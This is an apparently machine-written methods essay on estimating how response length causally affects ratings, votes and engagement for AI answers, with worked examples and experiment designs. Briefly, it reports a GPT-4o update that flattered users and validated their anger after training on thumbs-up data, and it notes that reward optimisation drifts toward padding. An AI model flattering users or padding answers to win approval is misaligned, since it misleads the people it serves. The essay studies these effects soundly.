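# Estimating the causal effect of response length on preference and engagement

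## Why the raw link between length and approval misleads

Response length is the number of words the reader sees in an AI system's answer, though some studies count characters or tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Longer answers tend to win more approval. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate answers, one standard deviation of extra length went with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings, after controlling for the prompt, the model and the answer's position. But longer answers also tend to say more, come from different models and take longer to arrive, any of which could affect approval. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) measures the effect of the delay while controlling for length. The causal effect of length is how much approval would change if an answer made the same points in more or fewer words.

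### What the signals are and where they go

A preference signal is a judgement, such as a vote between two answers, a rating or a thumbs-up. An engagement signal is a user action, such as reading on, asking a follow-up question or returning another day. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, used both kinds to develop the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict thumbs-up reactions and whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of an answer. The two kinds of signal are loosely correlated. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) found that, among users of Meta's assistant, a thumbs-up share ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 5% higher odds of activity in the second week.

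Preference signals enter training through a reward model, which scores answers. Developers collect pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and fit the reward model so that the preferred answer tends to get the higher score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. Whatever raises the score becomes more common, whether or not it makes the answer better. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI believes the new signal probably contributed. Tests with a small number of users had looked favourable, but the company began withdrawing the update three days after release. A preference for long answers would enter a model the same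 way, though length was not the problem in this case.

Votes also rank models on the public site Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which shows visitors two anonymous answers and asks which is better. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and sets the probability that A beats B at σ(β_A − β_B), where the logistic function σ maps any number to a probability. Arena also began ranking by engagement in June 2026, when, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it opened a leaderboard that scores AI agents on behaviour such as file downloads, retries and disapproval.

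When companies run randomised tests of engagement, they usually compare whole models. Meta gave random groups of users either a new model or the old one for seven days at a time, and Nie and colleagues report that seven of eight newly deployed models raised engagement, the best by 19.4% on a measure of depth. Because users were assigned at random, those gains can be attributed to the new models. But a new model can differ from the old one in tone, content and length at once, so the tests don't show how much of any gain came from length.

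Developers need to know whether length itself earns approval or whether the content that comes with it does. If extra words earn approval on their own, training on votes will produce padding and leaderboards will favour verbose models, but if content earns it, a penalty on length will remove material that readers wanted. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that on two of three datasets, most of the reward gained in training came from a shift towards longer outputs. On those two datasets, a reward based only on hitting a longer target length did about as well as the learned reward in simulated comparisons. Its win rates over the starting model were 56% and 64%, compared with 58% and 63% for the learned reward.

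Developers have since curated their data and penalised length, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477). An older reward model favoured the verbose version. Several newer ones penalised it, in some cases enough to prefer a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model with a length penalty, which cut its mean answer length from 204 tokens to 170. Its expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The paper also surveyed 30 published works on removing such biases and found none that reported the evidence needed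 to certify success.

### Effects, associations and confounders

A potential outcome is the response a reader would give to a particular version of an answer. The potential outcome for a version with w words, Y(w), is 1 if the reader would approve and 0 if not. The effect of going from 200 words to 400 on that reader is Y(400) − Y(200). Nobody can observe this difference directly, because reading one version affects how a reader judges the other. Researchers can only hope to estimate its average over many readers and answers.

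Raw data offer a different quantity, the approval rate of answers that happened to have 400 words minus the approval rate of answers that happened to have 200. This is an association. It compares different answers, and it splits exactly into two parts:

association = E[Y(400) − Y(200) | long] + ( E[Y(200) | long] − E[Y(200) | short] )

E is an average, "long" means the answers that actually had 400 words, and "short" means those that had 200. The first term is the effect of length on the long answers. The term in brackets is the head start, which is how much better the long answers would have done than the short ones if both had been 200 words long. The association equals the effect only when the head start is zero.

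Longer responses can get more approval for reasons other than their length because of confounders, which are factors that affect both length and the reader's response. Thoroughness is the obvious candidate, since a model with more to say writes more words, and readers may like what it says. The model's identity can also be a confounder if a stronger model is also wordier.

### A constructed example

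The numbers in this example are invented, so that the true effect is known. Suppose an answer's chance of approval is

0.40 + 0.02 × (words / 100) + 0.20 if the content is thorough.

In this example, the formula for the approval rate adds 2 points for every 100 words and 20 points for thorough content. Half of the answers are thin and 200 words long, and the other half are thorough and 400 words long. The formula gives an approval rate for all four combinations of length and content, but only two of them occur.

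| | 200 words | 400 words |
|---|---|---|
| Thin content | 44% (occurs) | 48% (never occurs) |
| Thorough content | 64% (never occurs) | 68% (occurs) |

An analyst who has only lengths and votes sees approval rise from 44% to 68% as length increases by 200 words. That 24-point gap gives a raw slope of 12 points per 100 words, six times the true figure of 2. In the table, length adds 4 points along either row, and content accounts for a 20-point difference down either column. Those 20 points are the head start that thorough answers would have over thin ones at equal length.

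The same arithmetic gives a general rule for the slope. The share of thorough answers climbs from 0 to 1 over 200 words, or by 0.5 per 100 words, and each unit of that share is worth 20 points:

raw slope = 2 + 20 × 0.5 = 12

Someone who trusted the raw slope and padded every thin answer to 400 words would expect an approval rate of 68% and get 48%.

### What regression control achieves

The usual remedy is to include the other influences in a regression alongside length. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) did this for Arena's votes by adding style terms to the Bradley–Terry model. If length is the only style term, the probability that A beats B is σ(β_A − β_B + γΔ), where Δ is the gap in length as a proportion of the two answers' combined length. A 20-token gap therefore matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than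 between answers of 500 and 520. Length was the dominant style factor, and after this adjustment GPT-4o-mini, which had ranked surprisingly high, dropped below most of the leading models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar adjustment for length, formatting and loading time, and length-controlled win rates apply the same idea to automatic benchmarks.

In the fullest recent study of this kind, *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes across 116 models on compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They rebuilt each answer as it stood when the user voted, then fitted a regression with formatting (bold, headers, lists, code blocks and emoji), a second that added length, and a third that also added readability, vocabulary variety and sentence structure. Each regression included a term for every model to remove stable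 differences between models. One standard deviation more bold type went with 29.1% higher odds of winning without these terms, but only 11.0% higher odds with them.

Length had the largest coefficient when it was modeled with the formatting measures, but that coefficient shrank substantially once the language measures were added. In the full model, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning (95% interval 5.7 to 10.6), which would raise a 50% chance of winning to roughly 52%. The association for vocabulary variety, using a measure that barely depends on length, was twice as large, at 16.8%.

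The 8.3% is also less stable than its interval suggests. When Zilinskas and colleagues kept only the votes on randomly chosen pairs of models, it fell to 5.0%. When they split the answers at the median length, it was 44.6% among the shorter answers and 6.3% among the longer ones. Readers may stop caring about extra words once an answer is long enough, but it could equally be that when two short answers differ in length, the shorter one is often incomplete and the longer one complete.

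The true effect could be larger than 8.3%, and the shrinkage may have moved the estimate away from it, because some of the added variables are closely related to length. One of them, the type-token ratio, is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so it falls automatically as a text grows. Its coefficient was −26.3%, and the regression may have attributed part of length's effect to it. Unmeasured thoroughness pushes the length coefficient up, while controls like this ratio can push it down, and the output does not show which error is larger.

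The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. If it had removed only bias, the adjusted ranking should have agreed better with measures of capability that don't involve votes. Instead, the ranking's rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, fell from 0.717 to 0.635 over 38 models. The interval for that change just includes zero, so the drop is weak evidence that the adjustment removed real differences in quality, and it gives no sign that the ranking improved.

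### Why it cannot finish the job

A regression can control only for what has been recorded, and logs do not record how thorough an answer is. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question on which one answer sets out its steps. The steps make the answer longer and may well make it more accurate, so the coefficient on length combines the effects of length and accuracy. Adding a term for each model does not solve this, because the same model can set out its steps in one answer and skip them in the next.

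In the constructed example, every thorough answer has 400 words and every thin one has 200, so even a perfect record of thoroughness would not help separate its effect from that of length. Real data can come close to this. In the human comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), which tests ways of assessing the quality of written work, the longer output was also the higher-quality one in 99.3% of cases. People chose the higher-quality output 66.9% of the time, but a preference for length would explain those votes about as well as a preference for quality.

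Some overlap makes regression possible but leaves it dependent on the quality of the record. Change the example so that half of the thin answers have 100 words and half have 300, while half of the thorough answers have 300 and half have 500. Both kinds now occur at 300 words. With a very large sample:

| What the regression includes | Estimated points per 100 words |
|---|---|
| Length only | 7.0 |
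| Length and a label for thoroughness that is right 80% of the time | 5.9 |
| Length and a perfect record of thoroughness | 2.0 |

Adjusting for a label that is 80% accurate removes only about a fifth of the error. Among answers with the same label, the longer ones are still more likely to be thorough, so the estimated effect of length still includes some of the effect of content. More votes would narrow the interval around 5.9 but would not change the estimate itself.

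Researchers have tried to build such labels. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) includes both length and unique content in a regression, using a language model to estimate how much of one answer's meaning is missing from the other. The unique-content measure is sensible to include, but it does not distinguish useful passages from irrelevant or wrong ones. How far it falls short of a perfect record is unknown, and the table shows how much the results depend on this.

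In the two arena studies, Li and colleagues call their analysis observational and say they want to run randomised trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues ask for an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed. Four types of design try to work without a measure of content, and each uses a substitute for it.

In randomised shortening and expansion, researchers prepare a shorter and a longer version of the same answer and randomly choose which one each reader sees. The content of the original then cannot influence the length, though the rewriting must leave that content unchanged.

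An instrumental variable is an outside factor that changes response length, is as good as random, and affects readers only through length. The variation in length that it produces is therefore unrelated to how thorough an answer would otherwise have been.

Designs based on length limits compare answers on either side of a cutoff. Answers that would have run slightly over the limit should be similar, in content and every other respect, to those that would have ended slightly under it, so a jump in approval at the cutoff is evidence that the limit caused it.

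Mediation analysis starts from a cause whose total effect is already known, such as the switch to a new model in an A/B test, and estimates how much of that effect passes through length. It has no measure of content, so it assumes that the recorded variables capture everything that affects both length and the reader's response. Relaxing this assumption requires a design that also varies length at random.

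## Deciding which effect of length to estimate

There is more than one way to lengthen an answer, and readers may respond differently to each. The expression Y(400) − Y(200) does not distinguish between them because it specifies only the number of words. A fuller notation is Y(w, c), the response a reader would give to an answer with w words and content c.

### Restating, adding and cutting off

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to freeze cooked rice. The table gives a short answer and three rewrites of it. Here c is the original content, c⁺ is that content with some information added, and c⁻ is the content left after a cut.

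| Version | Text | Words | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes. Cool the rice within an hour, freeze it in a sealed bag and reheat it thoroughly. | 17 | |
| Restated | Yes, you can freeze cooked rice. Cool the rice down within an hour of cooking it, put it in a bag, seal the bag, freeze it, and reheat it thoroughly before you eat it. | 34 | Y(34, c) − Y(17, c) |
| Information added | Yes. Cool the rice within an hour, because bacteria that survive cooking multiply in warm rice. Freeze it in a sealed bag for up to a month, and reheat it thoroughly until it steams. | 34 | Y(34, c⁺) − Y(17, c) |
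| Cut off | Yes. Cool the rice within an hour, freeze it | 9 | Y(9, c⁻) − Y(17, c) |

The two longer versions have the same number of words, so comparing them shows the effect of the added information. The cut-off version lacks the reheating step and stops mid-sentence, which readers may dislike regardless of length.

In the constructed example, restating a thin 200-word answer in 400 words raises its approval rate from 44% to 48%. Adding enough information to make it a thorough 400-word answer raises the rate to 68%. Cutting off a thorough 400-word answer halfway lowers the rate from 68% to 44% if the missing half is what made it thorough, and lowers it further if readers mind the abrupt ending. A 200-word difference therefore changes approval by 4 points or 24, depending on how the content changes. The developer who padded thin answers relied on the raw slope of 12 points per 100 words,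 which overstated the gain. The slope would have predicted the gain correctly if the developer had made the answers thorough.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, call the 4-point kind of effect an isolated effect. It compares two values of one attribute of a text while everything else in the text follows the same distribution, P*, on both sides:

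isolated effect = E[Y(400, c) − Y(200, c)], with c drawn from P*

A natural effect, by contrast, lets the rest of the text vary as it usually does with the attribute, and here it is 24 points. *Text-Transport* (2023) argues for natural effects because some attributes hardly ever occur alone. For instance, optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, so the effect of optimism without positive emotion is hard to interpret. That argument is weaker for length, since an editor can pad or condense any text while keeping its points.

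### Why an effect needs a stated intervention

Causal inference assumes consistency, which means that a reader's response to a long answer is their potential outcome for "long". The assumption fails if "long" covers versions that readers would respond to differently. Suppose a rewriting tool pads half of the thin answers in the constructed example and makes the other half thorough. The average gain is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 24 = 14 points. A tool with a different mix of padding and information would give a different "effect of length" for the same readers.

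Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *RATE* when they measured what reward models respond to. They told a language model to make each answer longer or shorter and change nothing else. One answer listed smaller form factors among the advantages of SSDs, and the longer version added information by explaining what SSD stands for. Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable and point out that changing the instruction changes the attribute under study. They rewrite every answer twice to cancel other unintended changes.

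Asking a model to be brief is another intervention. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a cue that the user prefers short answers cut the median answer of one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 530 words to 152. The share of decision-critical items it included fell from 96% to 89%, and the share of optional items fell from 61% to 37%. The cue therefore removed content, but far more selectively than truncating the longer answers at 152 words would have.

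The effect to estimate also depends on whether the intervention changes the text or the reader's impression of it. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) separates the effect of telling writers to use a property from the effect of readers perceiving it, and notes that the first is well defined because someone could give the instruction. These effects can differ for length because readers can misjudge it. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), participants more often rated summaries as longer than extracted sentences of the same length, perhaps because the summaries had more content. A developer can set the word count directly but can only influence how long an answer seems.

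### Is a preference for information a bias?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the quality of an answer into two parts. Desirability is the probability that a judge accepts the answer. It depends on such things as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition it does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure with conditional entropy and which tends to rise with length. For an answer z to an instruction x, as seen by a judge e,

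Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x)

where Q is quality, D desirability and H information mass, all for judge e. A model's win rate is the share of instructions on which its answer has higher quality than a baseline answer.

Hu and colleagues tested this on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark. GPT-4 wrote the answers and judged them against its ordinary ones. To vary desirability alone, they pasted each ordinary answer three times or asked for answers full of trivia and tangents. Both kinds had about the same information mass as the ordinary answers, and both won less than half of their comparisons. To vary information mass, they asked for concise answers, which won 16.0% of comparisons, or detailed ones, which won 65.8%. A panel of 25 people who work with language models gave similar results, 10.8% and 61.6%. They conclude that length affects the win rate mainly by adding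 information.

The pasted answers come closest to testing the effect of words alone, and they are evidence that a strong judge does not reward sheer bulk. A weaker judge may reward it, since the pasted answers won significantly more often when the small model Llama 3 8B did the judging. But pasting is a crude form of padding, and the framework attributes its failure to lower desirability without measuring desirability separately. The entropy measure also appears to count information that no reader wants, since it gave answers full of trivia about the same score as ordinary ones.

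If the conclusion is right, judges prefer longer answers largely because they contain more information. That doesn't seem like a bias, since people ask questions to find things out. Correcting the votes for length would then remove some of the quality they were meant to measure.

But readers may reward the appearance of information. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a participant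 rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. Guessing would give 0.50.

Most of those participants knew little about the subjects. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* were experts, and length mattered to them as well. In 300 comparisons they had chosen an excellent piece of legal work over a weaker one 70.3% of the time. The researchers then regenerated the weaker piece so that it exceeded the excellent one by about as many words as it had previously fallen short. When the same lawyers judged the new pairs, the excellent piece won only 43.7%. If the reversal changed nothing but the sign of length's contribution L, and Q now stands for everything else, then

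0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 and 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

which gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0. About two-thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage would be due to length. The 95% interval for L is wide, at 5.7 to 20.5 points, and the longer pieces may have contained more useful analysis, so the result fits both the charge of bias and the defence against it.

Approval alone cannot settle the dispute, because readers who are well informed and readers who merely feel well informed give the same approval. Measuring a second outcome helps to distinguish them. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, the preferred answers were systematically longer, but preference was associated with lower scores on safety-critical criteria. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that students more often showed understanding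 after answers with concrete elaboration. With elaboration held fixed, each additional 100 words was associated with about 20% lower odds of understanding and 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. These associations may not be causal, since students who were more confused to begin with may have received longer answers. They do suggest that added information can help while added wordiness hurts, in which case a single effect of "longer answers" would average a benefit and a harm.

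### Words or proportions

An effect per 100 words assumes that going from 100 to 200 words has the same effect as going from 900 to 1,000. An effect per doubling, which a regression on the logarithm of length estimates, assumes that going from 100 to 200 words has the same effect as going from 500 to 1,000. An experiment by Hu and colleagues allows a comparison of the two scales. They had GPT-4 answer the same instructions within five word ranges and then judge the results against its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. The last two columns below convert their win rates into slopes.

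| Average words | Win rate | Points per extra 100 words | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | | |
| 355 | 47.3% | 12.7 | 20.7 |
| 541 | 62.6% | 8.2 | 25.1 |
| 708 | 71.2% | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| 913 | 67.0% | −2.1 | −11.5 |

Up to about 700 words, the gain per doubling of length was fairly steady, while the gain per 100 words fell by more than half. Beyond that, longer answers did worse, and a single slope can't represent that reversal on either scale. Content changed along with length in this experiment, so the curve describes the effect of saying more, and padding might have a different effect. A study that covers a wide range of lengths can estimate the effect of each step separately before fitting any slope.

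### Own length or the gap within a pair

A chat user normally sees one answer, so the effect of interest is the effect of that answer's own length. A vote compares two answers, so its potential outcome depends on both lengths. Adding 100 words to each answer might raise both ratings without changing any votes.

An answer's win rate can depend heavily on the length of the answer it is compared with. When Hu and colleagues replaced the ordinary GPT-4 comparison answers with ones in the same length range as the answer under test, the human win rate of the concise answers rose from 10.8% to 29.6%, and that of the detailed answers fell from 61.6% to 56.0%.

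Which response is longer may matter more than how much longer it is, in which case even the gap in length is the wrong variable. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench*, where the better piece was almost always the longer one, it won 64.0% of the time when the gap was under about 340 words and 65.7% when it was over about 960. Reversing which piece was longer cut the better piece's win rate by 26.7 points. This would make sense if the lawyers noticed which piece was longer but paid little attention to how much longer. A slope per 100 words would then understate the effect of a small change that makes an answer the longer of the two, and overstate the effect of adding words to an answer that is already longer.

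### Lengthening short answers or shortening long ones

If being long is the treatment, the effect on the treated is the average of Y(long) − Y(short) over answers that are already long, and it tells a developer what shortening them would cost. The effect on the untreated is the same average over answers that are now short, and it gives the gain from lengthening them. With a share p of long answers, the overall average is

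average effect = p × effect on the treated + (1 − p) × effect on the untreated

Reber and colleagues found that the two can differ substantially for reward models and see no general reason for them to agree.

They agree in the constructed example because every answer gains 2 points per 100 words. Suppose instead that extra words do nothing for thin answers, while thorough answers gain 4 points per 100 words because they are dense and benefit from more space. Going from 200 words to 400 then adds nothing to the short, thin answers and 8 points to the long, thorough ones. The overall average is still 4 points. A developer who relied on that average would expect padding the short answers to gain 4 points when it gains nothing, and condensing the long ones to lose 4 points when it loses 8.

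Some of these effects may not exist. A writer can always add words to a short answer, but a long, dense answer may have no possible 200-word version with the same content. Lin and colleagues require overlap, meaning that each kind of content has some chance of appearing with either value of the attribute. Excluding answers that fail this condition keeps the average meaningful, but the result doesn't apply to the excluded answers.

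### One average or many

The effect of length varies with the task and setting. In the comparison of spoken and visual explanations, longer explanations helped people catch a system's errors when shown on a screen but made them worse at it when read aloud. People differ too, and the fullest evidence on this comes from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. It reanalysed data from 1,396 people who had stated how important seven qualities of AI answers were to them, such as factuality, creativity and safety, and had then rated answers from up to four models to the same prompt. The survey did not ask about length.

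For the average participant, one standard deviation of extra length (on a log scale) was associated with a rating 0.23 standard deviations higher. This association varied between participants, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If it is normally distributed, about 9% of people would tend to rate longer answers lower. The association was also stronger for longer prompts and in conversations about controversial topics.

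The seven stated priorities, taken relative to one another, did not detectably predict how much weight a person gave to length, but direct requests about length did. The researchers found these requests in optional comments that participants wrote after each conversation, picking out those that asked for shorter or longer answers. A participant who had asked for shorter answers in one in five of their other conversations gave length about 1.2 fewer rating points per standard deviation, where the average was 5.56. The difference was about 0.7 points when only earlier conversations were counted, so the comments were not just reactions to the answers being rated. These figures are rough because the coding rules missed most indirect requests.

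Such requests could identify groups for whom the effect of length differs, but there is too little data to estimate weights for single individuals. The median participant had six conversations, and weights estimated from two random halves of a person's conversations had a correlation of only 0.02. All of these weights are also associations, and they come from conversations with late-2023 models whose median answer was 57 words. A causal study would vary length experimentally and estimate its effect separately for people who ask for brevity and people who ask for detail.

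The table below matches common practical questions to the effects that would answer them.

| Practical question | Change to make | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Does padding win votes? | Restate short answers in more words | Isolated effect on the untreated |
| Should the model say more? | Add information to short answers | Joint effect of words and information on the untreated |
| Can the model be more concise without losing approval? | Restate long answers in fewer words | Isolated effect on the treated |
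| What would a hard length limit cost? | Cut off answers that exceed the limit | Effect of the cut on those answers |
| Would a model keep its lead if its answers were no longer than its rivals'? | Give both answers in each pair the same length, with content unchanged | Controlled direct effect: the model's advantage with length held fixed |
| Do longer answers win approval without helping readers? | Restate some answers and add information to others | Effects of each change on approval and on accuracy or understanding |
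| Should different users get answers of different lengths? | Restate answers in more or fewer words for each group of users | Isolated effect within each group |

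## Randomising the length of an answer

In the constructed example, the logs contain no thin 400-word answers and no thorough 200-word ones. An experimenter can create them by restating the thin answers in 400 words and condensing the thorough ones to 200, then randomly choose which version each reader sees. Approval is 4 points higher for the long version of either kind of answer, which gives the true effect of 2 points per 100 words without the experimenter having to measure thoroughness.

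*Causal Effects of Brevity on Style and Success in Social Media* (Gligorić, Anderson and West, 2019) reports an unusually careful experiment of this kind on Twitter posts. The same procedure would work for AI answers with few changes.

### The procedure

The experimenter begins by sampling answers from the population the conclusion should cover, such as short answers for a study of padding. Gligorić and colleagues sampled 60 Twitter posts of exactly 250 characters, each by a different writer. The limit was 280 characters, so the writers had probably not trimmed these posts to fit. Each writer had between 4 and 65 followers, which excluded influential users whose writing might be unusually good.

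Writers then produce versions of each answer at set lengths. In the Twitter experiment, 99 crowd workers shortened the posts to eight target ranges, from 211–215 characters down to 36–40, and the submission form rejected any text outside the range. A ninth version, the baseline, was only one to five characters shorter than the original, so it showed the effect of light editing without substantial shortening. Every post had a version at all nine lengths. If only the posts that were easy to shorten had reached the shortest lengths, differences between posts could have been mistaken for effects of length.

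The next step is to check that the shortened text kept the content. The researchers wrote three comprehension questions about the main information in each post, and workers who had never seen the original answered them from the shortened text. If any answer was wrong, another worker shortened the post again. This is better than dropping failed versions, which would leave only the posts that are easiest to shorten without losing meaning at the shortest lengths. The researchers exempted the 36–40 character versions because keeping the meaning at that length proved practically impossible. For an AI answer, a checklist of its claims, steps and warnings could serve the same purpose as the questions.

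Even a few failures can distort the result. Suppose that in the constructed example, 10% of the thorough answers become thin when a writer condenses them to 200 words. Approval of the condensed versions falls from 64% to 62%, so the gap with the 400-word originals grows from 4 points to 6. The estimated effect is then 3 points per 100 words instead of the true 2.

Each item is a prompt and its original answer. Raters are randomly assigned to see either the short or the long version of an item, so the topic, difficulty and source model are the same for both versions.

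The delay before an answer appears also has to be the same for every version, because waiting can change ratings. Washington Square News (2026) describes an experiment that randomly delayed identical chatbot answers by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds were more likely to find the answers less thoughtful. According to *Worth the Wait?*, ratings after 9 and 20 seconds did not differ. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), some participants expected a well-planned answer after a wait, while others wondered whether their connection had failed. An experimenter can avoid the problem by preparing every version in advance and showing it in full after a fixed delay. If the delay varies with length, the experiment estimates their combined effect, which may be what a developer wants to know before releasing a wordier model.

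Raters should not know that the study is about length, since they might reward or punish it deliberately. Gligorić and colleagues did not tell raters the study's purpose and excluded everyone who had worked on the shortening. For each pair they judged, the 623 raters saw the edited version beside its original, in random order, and picked one. Each of the 540 pairs received 50 votes, 27,000 in all. The researchers discarded votes from people who failed attention checks, rushed, or always chose the same side.

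For single ratings, the analysis can be a regression with a separate intercept for each item:

Y = α_i + β × (assigned words / 100) + error

Y is 1 if the rater approves and 0 if not, α_i is the intercept for item i, and β is the effect of 100 additional words. The intercept absorbs everything that the versions of an item have in common, including how thorough they are. The regression should use the randomly assigned length, even if the writers missed it slightly. A condensed version may exceed its target because the writer kept more of the content, so its actual length would partly measure content.

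Ratings of the same item tend to resemble each other, as do ratings from the same person, so treating them all as independent gives a confidence interval that is too narrow. Clustering the standard errors by item and by rater allows for both kinds of resemblance, but it is unreliable with only a handful of items. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) had ten items and used a permutation test instead. The test shuffled the labels "long" and "short" 20,000 times among the people who had rated the same item, and counted how often the shuffled labels produced a difference as large as the real one. This tests for an effect on those ten items, and whether the result extends to other items depends on how typical the ten are.

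### What each kind of rewrite disturbs

A writer can change the length of an answer in four main ways, and each of them changes something else too.

| Method | What the writer does | What else can change | Result in the constructed example, per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Stops the text at the target length | Later points and the conclusion disappear | 12 points or more |
| Condensation | Makes the same points in fewer words | Density, tone and polish | 2 points if all the content survives |
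| Padding | Repeats points or adds filler | Repetition and the appearance of effort | 2 points |
| Elaboration | Adds reasons, examples or details | Content, with new chances for error | 12 points if it makes thin answers thorough |

Truncation is easy and exactly repeatable, but its effect depends on how the model orders the content of its answers. An answer that opens with its conclusion loses less from a cut than one that builds up to it, so the same cut could affect one model's answers much more than another's.

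Shortening a text keeps its main points but can alter its tone. Gligorić and colleagues tracked individual words and found that verbs and negations were the most likely to be kept, and articles, adverbs, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs the least. Words for negative emotions were kept 64% of the time and words for positive emotions 54%. The shorter posts were therefore somewhat more negative, which could affect votes independently of length.

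An editor who condenses a text may also correct it. The baseline versions, which were edited but hardly shorter than the originals, won 58% of the votes against them, often because the editor had fixed typos. Comparing a condensed version with an unedited original would therefore mix the effect of brevity with the effect of these corrections. Comparing it with an edited version of the original length avoids this. Language models that rewrite answers create a similar problem.

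Padding can add information by accident, as happened with the SSD answer in *RATE*. *ConCISE* (2025), a study of how to measure conciseness, prompted GPT-4o to repeat and rephrase the points of an answer, keep every fact and add no new ones. But the same prompt asked for "extra explanations", which invites new content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to make answers more verbose. Its sample answer, which lists three benefits of exercise, gained a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of the stress hormone cortisol, which is elaboration rather than padding. A content check for padding therefore has to cover added information as well as missing information.

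### How many ratings it takes

Suppose an experiment compares thin 200-word answers with padded 400-word versions, whose true approval rates are 44% and 48%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance, or power, of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level. If all ratings are independent, each arm of the experiment needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.44 × 0.56 + 0.48 × 0.52) / (0.48 − 0.44)² ≈ 2,430 ratings

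The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the significance level and the power. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving that difference would roughly quadruple the number of ratings needed.

Ratings of the same text are not independent. The intra-item correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between items. If each item appears in only one arm and receives m ratings, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

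design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 40 ratings per item, even a small correlation of 0.05 between ratings of the same item gives a design effect of 2.95. Each arm then needs about 7,200 ratings, almost three times as many as if the ratings were independent.

Randomising within items recovers much of this loss. When the same items appear in both arms, whatever makes an item popular at either length cancels out of the comparison. It cancels fully only if lengthening has the same effect on every item. Let r be the correlation, across items, between the appeal of the short version and the appeal of the long one. With m ratings for each version, the factor becomes

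1 + (m − 1)ρ − mρr

The table applies these formulas with ρ = 0.05.

| Design | Factor | Ratings per arm | Original answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating per item, each item in one arm | 1.00 | 2,430 | 4,860 |
| 5 ratings per item, each item in one arm | 1.20 | 2,920 | 1,170 |
| 40 ratings per item, each item in one arm | 2.95 | 7,200 | 360 |
| 40 ratings per version, each item in both arms, r = 0.8 | 1.35 | 3,300 | 82 |
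| 40 ratings per version, each item in both arms, r = 1 | 0.95 | 2,300 | 58 |

When each item appears in only one arm, adding raters cannot make up for having too few items. Sixty items per arm are equivalent to at most 60 / 0.05 = 1,200 independent ratings, about half the number required, however many people rate them.

Ratings from the same person are also correlated. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), 61 community health workers in India each made two choices between versions of a chatbot, and the researchers treated the 122 choices as equivalent to 100 to 110 independent ones. By the design effect formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.11 to 0.22 between one person's choices. If each rater sees both short and long versions, a rater's general generosity cancels out, but a personal taste for long answers does not.

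The easiest way to gain statistical power is to widen the contrast in length. If the padded versions had 800 words and the effect stayed at 2 points per 100 words, the approval rates would be 44% and 56%, and about 270 independent ratings per arm would be enough. But the flattening win rates reported by Hu and colleagues suggest that the effect may not stay constant over such a range. Testing intermediate lengths would reveal this but would require more ratings. For a design with many lengths, simulation is easier than a formula. Gligorić and colleagues simulated votes with effects of different sizes and chose 60 posts and 50 votes per pair because those numbers were enough to detect a small slope.

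### Shortened posts and padded reviews

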